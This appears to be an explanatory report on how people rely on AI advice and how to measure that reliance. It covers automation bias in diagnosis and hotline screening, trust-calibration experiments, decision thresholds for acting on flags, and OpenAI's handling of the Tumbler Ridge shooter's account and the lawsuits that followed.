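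Knowing a system's average accuracy should in principle help people decide how far to rely on it, but it doesn't show them which verdicts are wrong. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, physicians reasoned better when they saw both the AI's general accuracy and a warning light for each case, but it's unclear from the trial which of the two helped.

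Reviewers' responses could also depend on whether the AI flags a problem or rules one out. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* cites a survey in which 76% of dermatologists said they would be more likely to biopsy a lesion they thought benign if the AI classified it as malignant. If they thought a lesion malignant and the AI classified it as benign, 73% said they would be no less likely to biopsy it. That is prudent, because a missed melanoma is usually worse than an unnecessary biopsy. But these are stated intentions, and the breast-screening readers missed more cancers when the AI had missed them.

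### Wrong advice in real work

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created a natural experiment. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. An algorithm estimates each child's risk of another report and of removal from home, and shows the worker the highest score among the children in the report. For some reports, the software miscalculated inputs about the family's earlier contact with child welfare, so it displayed the wrong score.

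De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that the workers were less likely to follow the miscalculated scores. They had heard the call and could look up the family's history. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* emphasises this access to correct records, without which the workers would have had much less information for checking a wrong score.

This is encouraging because the workers were deciding about real children and nobody had planted the errors. However, it doesn't show that they could tell when a score was wrong. A worker who ignored the scores and judged each family from the records would also disagree with wrong scores more often than with correct ones. A decision that departs from a wrong score may still be wrong, because even the correct score is only an estimate of risk.

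The county's rules also made scores that seemed too low easier to override than scores that seemed too high. A worker who thought a low score was wrong could open an investigation, but needed a supervisor's approval to close a report without one if the risk of removal from home scored 18 or more. The result therefore applies best to organisations where reviewers have independent information and the authority to disagree.

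Doctors have done worse with computer-read electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of wrong computer diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% the patient received unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

A more recent trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no sign that doctors copied a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. The researchers call this compelling evidence that doctors didn't directly adopt the chatbot's assessments, but comparing whole sets of notes could easily miss a doctor who occasionally accepted a wrong suggestion. The notes would also look alike if doctors had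 ignored the chatbot when it was right.

### Weighing harmful switches against helpful ones

The share of wrong advice that people accept doesn't show whether an AI does more harm than good. That depends on how often its advice turns a right answer into a wrong one, how often it does the reverse, and how often it is wrong in the first place:

net gain in accuracy = (1 − e) × C − e × H

Here e is the AI's error rate. C is the share of cases with right advice in which the reviewer switches from a wrong answer to the right one, and H is the share of cases with wrong advice in which the reviewer switches from the right answer to a wrong one.

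In the dermatology study, the AI was right in 4,237 cases, and dermatologists corrected themselves in 139 of them, so C is 3.3%. It was wrong in 1,115 cases, and they abandoned a right answer in 82, so H is 7.4%. (This leaves out nine changes that went against the AI's advice.) If C and H stayed the same, the result for 1,000 cases would depend on the error rate as follows:

| AI's error rate | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net gain |
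|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31 | 4 | 27 |
| 21% (as in the study) | 26 | 15 | 11 |
| 30% (as in the last 40 mammograms) | 23 | 22 | 1 |

An experiment that includes a lot of wrong advice to study over-reliance can therefore make a useful system look useless. Researchers can correct for this by measuring C and H separately and applying the system's error rate in actual use. The correction is only approximate, because reviewers may come to follow a more accurate system more often, which would raise both C and H.

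Overall accuracy can also hide missed events. In the worked example, an AI that called all 5,170 flags harmless would be right 96.5% of the time. Without AI advice, a reviewer who confirms 85% of the real events and wrongly confirms 20% of the harmless cases is right only 80% of the time. If she followed that AI on every flag, her accuracy would rise to 96.5%, but she would miss every real event.

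Organisations should therefore do the calculation separately for real events. Suppose a better AI wrongly calls 18 of the 180 flagged real events harmless. Working alone, the reviewer would have confirmed 15 of those 18, but with the AI's advice she dismisses 6 of the 15. The AI correctly identifies the other 162, including 24 that she would have missed alone, and she now catches 10 of those 24. In total, she misses 23 events instead of 27, but she would have caught 6 of the 23 without the AI.

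## How do experiments test whether trust matches reliability?

To test whether reviewers trust an AI about as much as they should, researchers have to measure both the AI's reliability and people's trust in it. In two experiments published in late 2026, clinicians reported somewhat less trust in an AI when its advice was wrong, but they still accepted much of that advice. Researchers disagree about which measure to use, and the choice affects how bad such a result looks.

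### Why a questionnaire isn't enough

Suppose nurses rate their trust in a sepsis alert at 4 out of 5. That is probably too high if one alert in thirty is real and may be too low if nearly all are. But even a hospital that knows the share of real alerts can't say which rating would be correct, because a point on a trust scale doesn't correspond to any amount of accuracy.

Trust ratings can be higher when a system is more reliable. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, trust averaged 3.14 among people with a more reliable system and 2.30 among those with a less reliable one. But there is no way to tell whether that 0.84-point difference is too large or too small for the difference in reliability.

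Experiments can ask people how likely the AI is to be right and compare their answers with how often it is right. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, did something similar with 418 members of the British public. Each person saw 15 AI assessments of skin lesions and rated their trust in each one, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy, all from 0 to 100. The three ratings were so closely correlated (0.87 to 0.93) that participants seem to have treated them as almost the same question.

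Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between these ratings and the AI's actual performance. They found no evidence that calibration improved with experience. This is only weak evidence against improvement, because their attempts to model calibration over time failed and participants didn't learn which assessments were right.

The set of cases a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in the distance between trust ratings and the AI's accuracy, while the introductory information explained about 3%. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that people noticed differences in the AI's performance, but the distance would differ between sets even if nobody did. If everyone rated their trust at 70, they would be 3 points out for an AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases (73%) and 17 points out for one that was right in 8 (53%). The ratings themselves are better evidence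 of what people noticed, and the set explained only about 6% of their variation.

Good calibration on average also isn't enough. If an AI is right 80% of the time, a reviewer who gives each verdict an 80% chance of being right is well calibrated but still doesn't know which 20% to reject.

People also don't always act on the trust they report. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) define trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, and point out that someone may follow a bank adviser they don't trust because the advice still seems the best option. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's questionnaire answers about relying on an AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, so they accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

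Trust ratings can also fail to reflect changes in a system's accuracy. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), changes in an image-detection system's accuracy had no detectable effect on users' trust ratings. Users who had to correct the system's output trusted it less, regardless of how its accuracy changed.

### What researchers vary

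Some experiments give one group a more reliable AI than another and compare the groups' trust ratings and how often they follow the AI's advice. The main confound is which cases the AI gets wrong. If the less reliable AI's extra errors fall on difficult cases, people may accept them because the cases are hard, regardless of how much they trust the AI. Researchers can reduce this problem by rotating the errors, so that each case comes with correct advice for some participants and incorrect advice for others.

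Some experiments change the automation's reliability during the task and measure whether trust and behaviour follow. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, people classified ships with help from automation that was right 90% of the time for one group and 60% for the other. After 40 decisions, the reliability changed to 75% for both groups for the remaining 80, without participants being told. Any difference between the groups after that would reflect their earlier experience.

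Such a difference could be reasonable. By the end, the automation had been right 80% of the time for one group and 70% for the other, so people who weighted all their experience equally should still have trusted it to different degrees. Before researchers call anyone miscalibrated, they need to decide whether trust should match the system's current reliability or its record so far.

The main confound in this design is time, because people also get tired or better at the task. To control for this, researchers can raise reliability for some participants and lower it for others, as *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* did in steps of ten percentage points between 50% and 100%. First impressions can still affect trust. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* predicted from earlier results that trust would fall even in the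 group whose automation was improving, because those people started with a poor system. The study measured dependence on the automation separately, since people's behaviour might follow reliability even when their trust doesn't.

Some experiments ask people for a first judgement before showing them the AI's advice, then count the helpful and harmful changes they make, as some reader studies do. Both share a confound, because committing to an answer first may make people more independent. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. People who answered first were about as accurate as people who saw the AI's prediction from the start, so the method doesn't always distort the result.

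In some experiments, researchers tell only some participants the right answer after each case, then compare how well each group's trust and behaviour follow the AI's reliability. But feedback also teaches people how to do the task and how good they are at it, so someone who stops following the AI may have learned to distrust it or may have gained confidence in their own judgement. Measuring self-confidence too, as *The Influence of Performance Feedback* did after every tenth trial, helps distinguish these explanations.

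Feedback at work is also more selective than in an experiment. A nurse who acts on a false alarm usually finds out that it was false, but a content reviewer who dismisses a real threat may never learn that it was real. Reviewers who learn mainly about false alarms could come to distrust a system that is right more often than they realise.

Researchers tell participants different accuracies for the same AI, some of them false, and measure how often participants follow it. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), Lai and Tan asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People accepted the machine's answers more often when they were told it was 50% accurate, which is no better than chance, than when they were told nothing about its accuracy. The effect almost disappeared when the researchers also explained the 50% as a frequency.

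Showing participants any reliability figure may make a system look tested. To separate this effect from the effect of how high the figure is, a study needs to include several different figures and a group that sees none. The figure may have a smaller effect in a long experiment than in a short one, because participants' experience with the system can contradict it.

### An AI that got worse

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors notice when an AI fails. They asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Participants learned beforehand that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. Its advice was right for nine of the first ten sounds, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

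Half of the participants classified each sound before they saw the advice and could then change their answer. The other half saw the advice first. Everyone rated their confidence in each answer and, after every fifth sound, their trust in the system.

| Both groups together | First ten sounds | Last ten sounds |
|---|---|---|
| AI's advice correct | 90% | 0% |
| Participants' final answers correct | 81.5% | 58.3% |
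| Trust in the system (1 to 5) | 3.40 | 3.03 |
| Confidence in own answers (1 to 5) | 3.39 | 3.04 |

For the first ten sounds, participants would have done better by always following the AI. After that, they did better than the AI but worse than people working without it. Performance without the AI was estimated from the first answers of participants who classified the sounds before seeing its advice.

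There were only two possible answers, so every mistake on the last ten sounds matched the AI's wrong advice. Participants gave the AI's wrong answer about 42% of the time. They would have made some of these mistakes without the AI, but the accuracy of the unaided answers did not fall significantly during the experiment.

Trust fell by less than half a point and was still about "neutral" when the AI was wrong every time. Afterwards, only 12.5% of participants mentioned without being asked that the system had become less reliable. When asked directly about changes, 37.5% said they had noticed.

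The decline may have been hard to spot because participants had to infer it from how often they disagreed with the AI. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. She would disagree with the AI on 2.6 of the first ten sounds on average, then on 4.4, 5 and finally 8. The early increases could easily be due to chance, and a disagreement doesn't show who is wrong.

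Participants seem to have partly blamed themselves. Those who answered first became less confident in their unaided answers, although those answers were no less accurate. Confidence had also clearly dropped by the third set of ten sounds, while trust in the AI did not clearly drop until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the claim of 96% accuracy may have led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI. That is plausible, but the experiment can't test it because everyone heard the same figure.

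Answering before seeing the advice did not help. On the last ten sounds, participants who did so were right 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the advice first. With 24 people in each group, this suggests that answering first is an unreliable safeguard, but it is weaker evidence that answering first does harm.

Several features of the experiment limit what it can show:

- **Fixed order.** Everyone met the AI at its best first and at its worst last, so tiredness could explain part of the decline. The steady accuracy of the unaided answers makes this less likely.
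- **Mismatched pictures.** For the last ten sounds, the researchers paired each recording with a picture of a different one, as an extra sign that the system was broken. The unaided answers used the same mismatched material without becoming significantly less accurate, but nobody can say how much the mismatch affected trust or the response to advice.
- **Inexperienced participants.** Final-year medical students made up 38% of the sample, and only 11 of the 48 participants were experienced physicians. Experience made no difference to the results, but a sample this small could easily hide one.
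- **Few missed events at first.** In the first 30 cases, the AI called seven normal sounds abnormal and only three abnormal sounds normal. Until the last ten, the experiment mostly tested whether people would reject false alarms.

A real malfunction might also develop more slowly or affect only some patients, and a doctor would normally have other information about each patient. The experiment is good evidence that people can overlook a severe failure over a short series of cases, but it doesn't show how long a hospital's doctors would take to notice one.

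### Less trust, but still acceptance

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) is a pilot study that compared trust with behaviour case by case. Fifty-nine nurses and nine physicians each read 21 invented patient descriptions with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation. Ten recommendations were right and eleven were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, rated their trust in it and then learned whether it had been right.

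| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations | 568 | 112 | 680 |
| Wrong recommendations | 374 | 374 | 748 |

Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations, an over-reliance rate of 50%. They rejected 112 of 680 correct recommendations, an under-reliance rate of 16.5%.

Signal detection theory can combine the two into a measure of how well participants told good advice from bad. Right advice takes the place of a real event, and accepting advice takes the place of raising an alarm:

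d' = z(568/680) − z(374/748) = 0.98 − 0 = 0.98

Participants could distinguish right advice from wrong, but not well. Accepting advice at random would score zero, and the better of the two reviewers in the worked example scored about 3.1 at telling real events from harmless ones. Pooling everyone's answers probably lowers the participants' score a little, because some people accept advice more readily than others.

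The table includes 50 cases in which participants gave no answer. One of the two sets of cases had a 45-second limit, and the researchers counted a missing answer as a rejection. Without these cases, over-reliance is 51.7% (374 of 724), under-reliance is 13.1% (86 of 654) and d' is about 1.08. These figures better describe what people decided, because running out of time isn't the same as rejecting advice, but the conclusion is much the same.

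Participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones, by 0.77 points on a seven-point scale after adjustment for other factors (95% interval 0.51 to 1.04). In one set of cases, average trust fell from 5.38 to 3.56 at the first wrong recommendation, before participants learned it was wrong. Still, 16 of the 34 people who saw that recommendation accepted it.

People could trust wrong recommendations less on average and still accept them often because the trust ratings for right and wrong recommendations overlapped widely. The averages differed by about 0.42 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, about a third of the wrong recommendations would have been trusted more than the average right one. Someone who accepts any recommendation she rates above 4 will accept both a 5.5 and a 4.7. Choudhury and colleagues rightly warn that the averages don't show that individuals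 recognised an error and accepted it anyway.

The 50% figure is a poor guide to clinical practice. More than half of the recommendations were wrong, most participants were nurses judging diagnoses, and the researchers did not independently verify credentials. Each case's recommendation was either right for everyone who saw it or wrong for everyone, so the wrong ones may have come with harder cases. Nobody judged the cases without AI, so the study can't show how many of the 374 mistakes people would have made anyway.

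### Counting only disagreements

Schemmer and colleagues argue that researchers should ask for a first answer and then leave out the cases where it already matched the AI's advice. If both say a lesion is benign, the final answer doesn't show whether the doctor relied on the AI or on herself. They propose two measures for the remaining cases, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) writes out as formulas. In words:

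relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers followed by right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice

The dermatologists studied by Küper and colleagues had a relative AI reliance of 10% and a relative self-reliance of 86%, where a perfect reviewer would score 100% on both.

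The same dermatologists look very different if agreements are included:

| | Under-reliance: wrong final answer after right advice | Over-reliance: wrong final answer after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 29% | 56% |
| Only cases where the first answer differed from the advice | 90% | 14% |

The first row suggests that the dermatologists' main problem was accepting wrong advice. The second shows that they rarely changed their minds, and that most of their wrong answers after wrong advice were answers they had given before seeing it. The second row is clearly the better measure of whether the AI misled them. Choudhury and colleagues' 50% is the same kind of figure as the first row's, so it can't be compared with the 14%.

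*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance. Ten counted all cases, and ten used the measures from Schemmer and colleagues. The other two classified every combination of first answer, advice and final answer as beneficial or detrimental. Their scheme uses the term "beneficial over-reliance" for correcting a wrong first answer after receiving correct advice, which other researchers call appropriate reliance. Over-reliance rates from different studies may therefore not be comparable. Twenty of the 22 studies used non-experts.

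Leaving out agreements makes the measures more informative but reduces the number of cases. In the earlier example of an AI that wrongly calls 18 real events harmless, the reviewer keeps 9 of her 15 right answers, so her relative self-reliance is 60%. Collecting these cases takes a year, and the 95% interval for that figure runs from about 36% to 80%.

A single combined score for appropriate reliance can also mislead, because if an AI is usually right, people can raise the score just by agreeing with it more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on whether people followed the advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, so there was no sign that the explanations helped people tell them apart.

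### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

These measures score people by whether the advice turned out to be right, which a reviewer can't know in advance. If an AI is right 90% of the time on a certain kind of case and the reviewer is right 60% of the time, she should normally follow its advice. The advice will still be wrong in one case in ten, and the usual measures will count her decision to follow it then as over-reliance.

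Guo and colleagues instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and knows how likely the person and the AI are each to be right. They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which a person goes with the AI. A person over-relies on the AI if their level is above the ideal decision-maker's and under-relies if it is below.

To illustrate the method, suppose a reviewer and an AI disagree on 100 cases, each with two possible answers. The AI is right in 80% of the 60 cases with clear scans and 30% of the 40 cases with blurred scans.

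| How the disagreements are settled | Times the AI's answer is chosen | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Always the reviewer's own answer | 0 | 40 |
| Always the AI's answer | 100 | 60 |
| Ideal: AI on clear scans, reviewer on blurred ones | 60 | 76 |
| Best possible while choosing the AI 70 times | 70 | 72 |
| Actual reviewer, choosing the AI for 70% of each kind | 70 | 54 |

The reviewer gets 22 fewer answers right than the ideal. Following the AI 70 times instead of 60 accounts for 4 of them, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. Following it on the wrong cases accounts for the other 18, which they call discrimination loss. (They divide both by the gap between the ideal and the better of the two fixed strategies, here 76 − 60 = 16, so that studies are easier to compare.)

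The distinction matters because the remedies differ. This reviewer over-relies on the AI by the definition above, but if she were told to follow it less and cut back to 60% on both kinds of scan, she would get 52 answers right instead of 54. She needs to know instead that the AI does badly on blurred scans.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. Bansal and colleagues had suggested that explanations failed to improve results because they made people rely on the AI too much. The re-analysis found that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

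In Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, the machine was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the human answers. The experiment was therefore a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together than either can alone, and a low score for the combination would not show that people had used the advice badly.

The main difficulty is working out what the ideal decision-maker could have known. When every case is different, researchers see each case's outcome but not the probability behind it. Guo and colleagues' main calculation treats the observed outcomes as if they were predictable, which makes the ideal decision-maker look better than anyone could be and exaggerates discrimination loss. They report that their conclusions held when they repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together.

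Without participants' first answers, Choudhury and colleagues' results allow only a rough analysis of this kind. Participants decided correctly on about 66% of the recommendations. With the same ability to tell correct recommendations from wrong ones (d') and the best threshold for accepting advice, they would have been right about 69% of the time. Their threshold was therefore a smaller problem than their difficulty in telling which recommendations were wrong.

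### Is calibrated trust the right goal?

Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers have applied trust calibration far beyond the problems it suits. The idea came from industrial automation, where an operator had to decide when to rely on a machine. They think it still works for well-defined problems, but that many decisions don't meet three of its assumptions.

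Trust calibration requires a known correct answer, because otherwise there is no reliability for trust to match. It also requires a stable standard, which an AI can undermine by changing what its users believe or want. Finally, it treats the available options as fixed. In Benk and Sokol's example, a hiker follows an AI's correct advice about which path is shorter. When a storm arrives, she finds no shelter there, and she slips and injures her head. Her trust in the advice about distance was justified, but she might have done better to wait or turn back.

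In event review, how much the objection matters depends on the event. A blood test can confirm a medication error, but if a platform bans a user who wrote about violence, nobody may ever learn whether the threat was real. The system's reliability in such cases is uncertain however carefully researchers measure trust. Reviewers can also look for more information or ask a colleague, and an experiment that only lets them accept or reject a flag misses both responses.

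Benk and Sokol apply the same criticism to Guo and colleagues, whose ideal decision-maker needs known outcomes and an agreed value for each. Benk and Sokol are right that better mathematics can't supply a missing correct answer. But they acknowledge that judging decisions by process instead of outcome is difficult, and they don't offer a tested measure to replace calibration. An organisation that reviews thousands of flags still has to find out how many events it misses, and seeded cases at least have known answers.

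Schlicker and colleagues propose two tests of human oversight that don't involve trust: whether people with the AI do better than the AI alone, and whether they do at least as well as people without it. In their experiment, participants failed the first test while the AI was working well and the second once it began to fail. Trust ratings are still useful for finding out why participants failed, because reviewers who believe a broken system need a different remedy from those who doubt it but accept its advice anyway.

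## When should a reviewed flag lead to action?

A reviewer can rarely be certain that a flagged event is real, so she has to decide how likely it must be before she acts. That threshold depends on how serious the consequences of a needless action would be compared with those of a missed event.

### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that a case is a real event, given everything the reviewer has seen. C_false is the cost of acting on a harmless case, and C_miss is the cost of failing to act on a real one. Acting costs (1 − p) × C_false on average, and not acting costs p × C_miss. Acting is better when the second amount is larger than the first, which is the same as:

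p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss and a needless action are equally bad, the reviewer should act when the probability that the flagged event is real is above 50%. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless action, she should act when the probability is above 1/101, or about 1%.

The average flag in the worked example has a 3.5% chance of being real. If a needless action counts as one unit of loss and a miss as 100, acting on every flag unread is therefore better than ignoring them all. Review does better than either, because the organisation can then act on some flags and not others. The table uses these weights and the reviewer who confirms 85% of the real flags and wrongly confirms 2% of the harmless ones.

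| Policy | Misses among the 180 flagged events | Needless actions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore every flag | 180 | 0 | 18,000 |
| Act on every flag | 0 | 4,990 | 4,990 |
| Reviewer with her present criterion | 27 | 100 | 2,800 |
| Same reviewer, acting above 1% | 4 or 5 | about 645 | about 1,100 |

The last row assumes the bell-curve model, with the same d' and a more lenient criterion. With her present criterion, she acts only when a case has at least a 15% chance of being real, which would be right if a miss were about six times as bad as a needless action. Managers can do this calculation for their own reviewers and ask whether they agree with the resulting ratio.

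With a 1% bar for action, about a fifth of the reviewer's actions would be for real events, not just 1%, because most real events are well above the bar.

### Why organisations set the bar higher

C_miss should include only the harm that action would have prevented. If acting on a real event prevents the harm one time in five, a cost ratio of 100 to 1 becomes 20 to 1, and the probability of a real event needed to justify action rises from about 1% to almost 5%.

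Each needless action can also do more harm as the number of them grows. A rapid response team that answers 645 needless calls a year has less time for other patients and may start to respond more slowly.

A company hears from users it wrongly reports to the police, but the victims of a threat it missed are usually strangers who may never learn that it had a warning. This gives the company a reason to set its threshold for reporting too high, at least until a missed threat becomes public.

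Organisations also have a better reason for caution, because the formula adds up harms to different people. Someone who is wrongly reported is harmed for the sake of other people's safety and gets nothing in return. Many people would object to a police search based on a 1% suspicion, even if the formula justified it.

A referral can seriously harm the person reported. OpenAI cited the arrest of a Brazilian farmer to support its claim that its referrals disrupt violent plots. According to Rijo, the man was accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators his queries without ChatGPT's replies.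 The referral may have saved the boy's life if the accusation is true, but if it is false, the man suffered far more harm than an unexpected police visit would have caused.

For catastrophic events, the formula gives thresholds too low for anyone to apply. If a mass shooting is 100,000 times as bad as a needless police visit, then under the formula the company should report anyone with more than a 0.001% chance of committing a mass shooting. No reviewer can tell a 0.001% chance from a 0.01% chance by reading a conversation. The formula is more useful for alerts such as those for sepsis, where a hospital can check its probability estimates against thousands of past patients.

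Different actions require different amounts of evidence. A nurse can recheck a patient's vital signs on a slight suspicion but should want more evidence before calling the response team. Similarly, a platform can reasonably ban an account on weaker evidence than it would need to call the police.

### "Credible and imminent"

OpenAI's threshold for telling the police is an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm. Unlike a probability threshold, it also depends on how soon the harm might happen.

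Suppose one user has a 20% chance of attacking somebody within the next year but has no plan yet, and another has a 2% chance of attacking somebody tonight. If the company reports every user whose chance of attacking is above 1%, it would report both. If it reports only imminent threats, it would not report the first user, who is ten times as likely to attack as the second.

There are good arguments for such a rule. Reviewers can't put reliable percentages on a stranger's intentions, but they can point to a weapon, a date or a named victim, and a colleague can check their reasoning. If the danger isn't immediate, reviewers may also have time to gather more evidence or try something less drastic than calling the police.

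But waiting makes sense only if someone keeps monitoring the user. When a platform bans a user without telling anyone, it can no longer see conversations that might show an attack becoming imminent. The user may also return under another account, which the platform then has to detect.

### Tumbler Ridge

Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge on 10 February 2026, almost eight months after OpenAI banned her account without telling the police. Given that gap, the staff who reviewed the account may have been right that no attack was imminent, in which case the rule for notifying the police failed even though they applied it correctly.

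The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* relays a Wall Street Journal report that a user had described gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed the posts, and some urged senior managers to contact the police. OpenAI told the Canadian government that staff had reviewed the user's account to decide whether it had broken the usage policies and whether to refer it to the police.

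The people suing OpenAI allege that two employees who reviewed the account considered the threat credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). No court has tested this allegation. OpenAI says the case did not meet its threshold.

OpenAI has since changed its criteria. *OpenAI's Letter to Minister Solomon* (O’Leary, 2026) went to Canada's AI minister 16 days after the shooting. According to The Logic, the company said in the letter that it would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today. The company also disclosed that the attacker had opened a second account after the ban.

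BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports that OpenAI now has mental health and behavioural specialists help assess difficult cases, and that its criteria make more allowance for users who don't state a target, means or time. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of people who repeatedly break its rules on violence, according to Reuters' *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (2026).

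OpenAI still uses the standard "imminent and credible" but now accepts less explicit evidence that a threat meets it. This probably lowers its decision criterion, though the specialists might also help it tell threats from fantasy.

It is also unclear whether the changes would have led OpenAI to act on the second account. Mark Follman, a Mother Jones journalist who read large parts of the chat history, asked whether OpenAI's systems had ever flagged that account. He had received no answer by late September 2026 (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*). If the systems never flagged the account, reviewers would never have seen it, and a lower bar for referral would have made no difference.

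### The lawsuits

Victims' relatives, survivors, the province of British Columbia and the local school district have brought 41 lawsuits against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a federal court in California. They argue that the company should have alerted the police. In April 2026, Altman said he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", DW reported. By early December 2026, the court had not decided whether OpenAI had a duty to alert the police or was negligent.

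As part of its defence, OpenAI argued in September that courts in British Columbia should hear the cases because the witnesses and records are there (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The province replied that the most important evidence, the chat logs and OpenAI's internal review records, is in the United States (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*). The review records matter most for judging the decision, because they should show what the staff saw and recommended in June 2025.

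In November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the cases on other grounds. It argued that the US constitution protects chatbot conversations as free speech and that the company had no duty to call the police. One plaintiff had compared OpenAI to a psychotherapist, who must warn the authorities about a patient's credible violent threats. Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* that the company rejects the comparison.

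According to Infobae, OpenAI also said that none of the more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and that use fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November. The lack of any mention of the school would have mattered more under a rule that required a named target, but OpenAI says its current criteria don't require one. Use fell months after the June review, so the drop can't show whether that decision was right.

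On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep most of the conversations sealed. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that she allowed the company to black out little more than instructions for making weapons. The order makes evidence public but does not decide the cases. The judge was due to hear arguments on 17 December about moving them to Canada.

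It is also uncertain whether the province's own suit will continue. Its government lost an election in the autumn, and the departing attorney general publicly asked the incoming premier to confirm that he would proceed with the case, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026).

### What one missed attack can't show

To judge OpenAI's rule, an outsider would need to know how many similar accounts its staff reviewed and how many of those users went on to hurt someone. If one in 50 did, a referral would be justified as long as a miss was at least 49 times as harmful as a needless police visit. If one in 50,000 did, a miss would have to be about 50,000 times as harmful. One account that ended in a mass shooting is compatible with either rate.

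OpenAI's statement that it would refer the account today has the same weakness, because the people who made it knew what had happened. A fairer test would mix the June 2025 file with other accounts flagged that month and give them all to reviewers who apply the new criteria without knowing the outcomes. If the reviewers referred this account and few others, the new criteria would look like an improvement. If they referred half the accounts, they would have caught this one only by reporting many other people.

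In March 2026, Canada's AI minister told OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether to refer it to the police, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026). This reassessment could have helped show when a flag should lead to action. A count of the cases that failed the old criteria but met the new ones would show how many extra referrals the change in criteria produces.

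The 200-odd referrals that OpenAI reported for the third quarter of 2026 don't fill this gap. Rijo notes that the company gave no earlier quarter for comparison and didn't say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but hasn't listed the figures it will include. It already publishes a count for child abuse, and its *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026.

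Even complete arrest figures would be hard to interpret. If the police visit someone who was planning an attack and he gives up the idea, the referral succeeded but may look like a false alarm. And an arrest doesn't prove that the person would have carried out the threat.

### The snack packet in Baltimore County

Reviewers can also make the right decision to no effect. In October 2025, software that searches camera footage for weapons mistook a student's snack packet for a gun outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Police arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed the 16-year-old, searched him and found no weapon.

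By then, reviewers had caught the mistake. The principal told families in a letter that the school district's security department had checked the alert, confirmed that there was no weapon and cancelled it. She also wrote that she had reported the matter to the school's resource officer, a police officer assigned there, who called the local precinct for support. When she made the report, she apparently didn't realise that the department had cancelled the alert.

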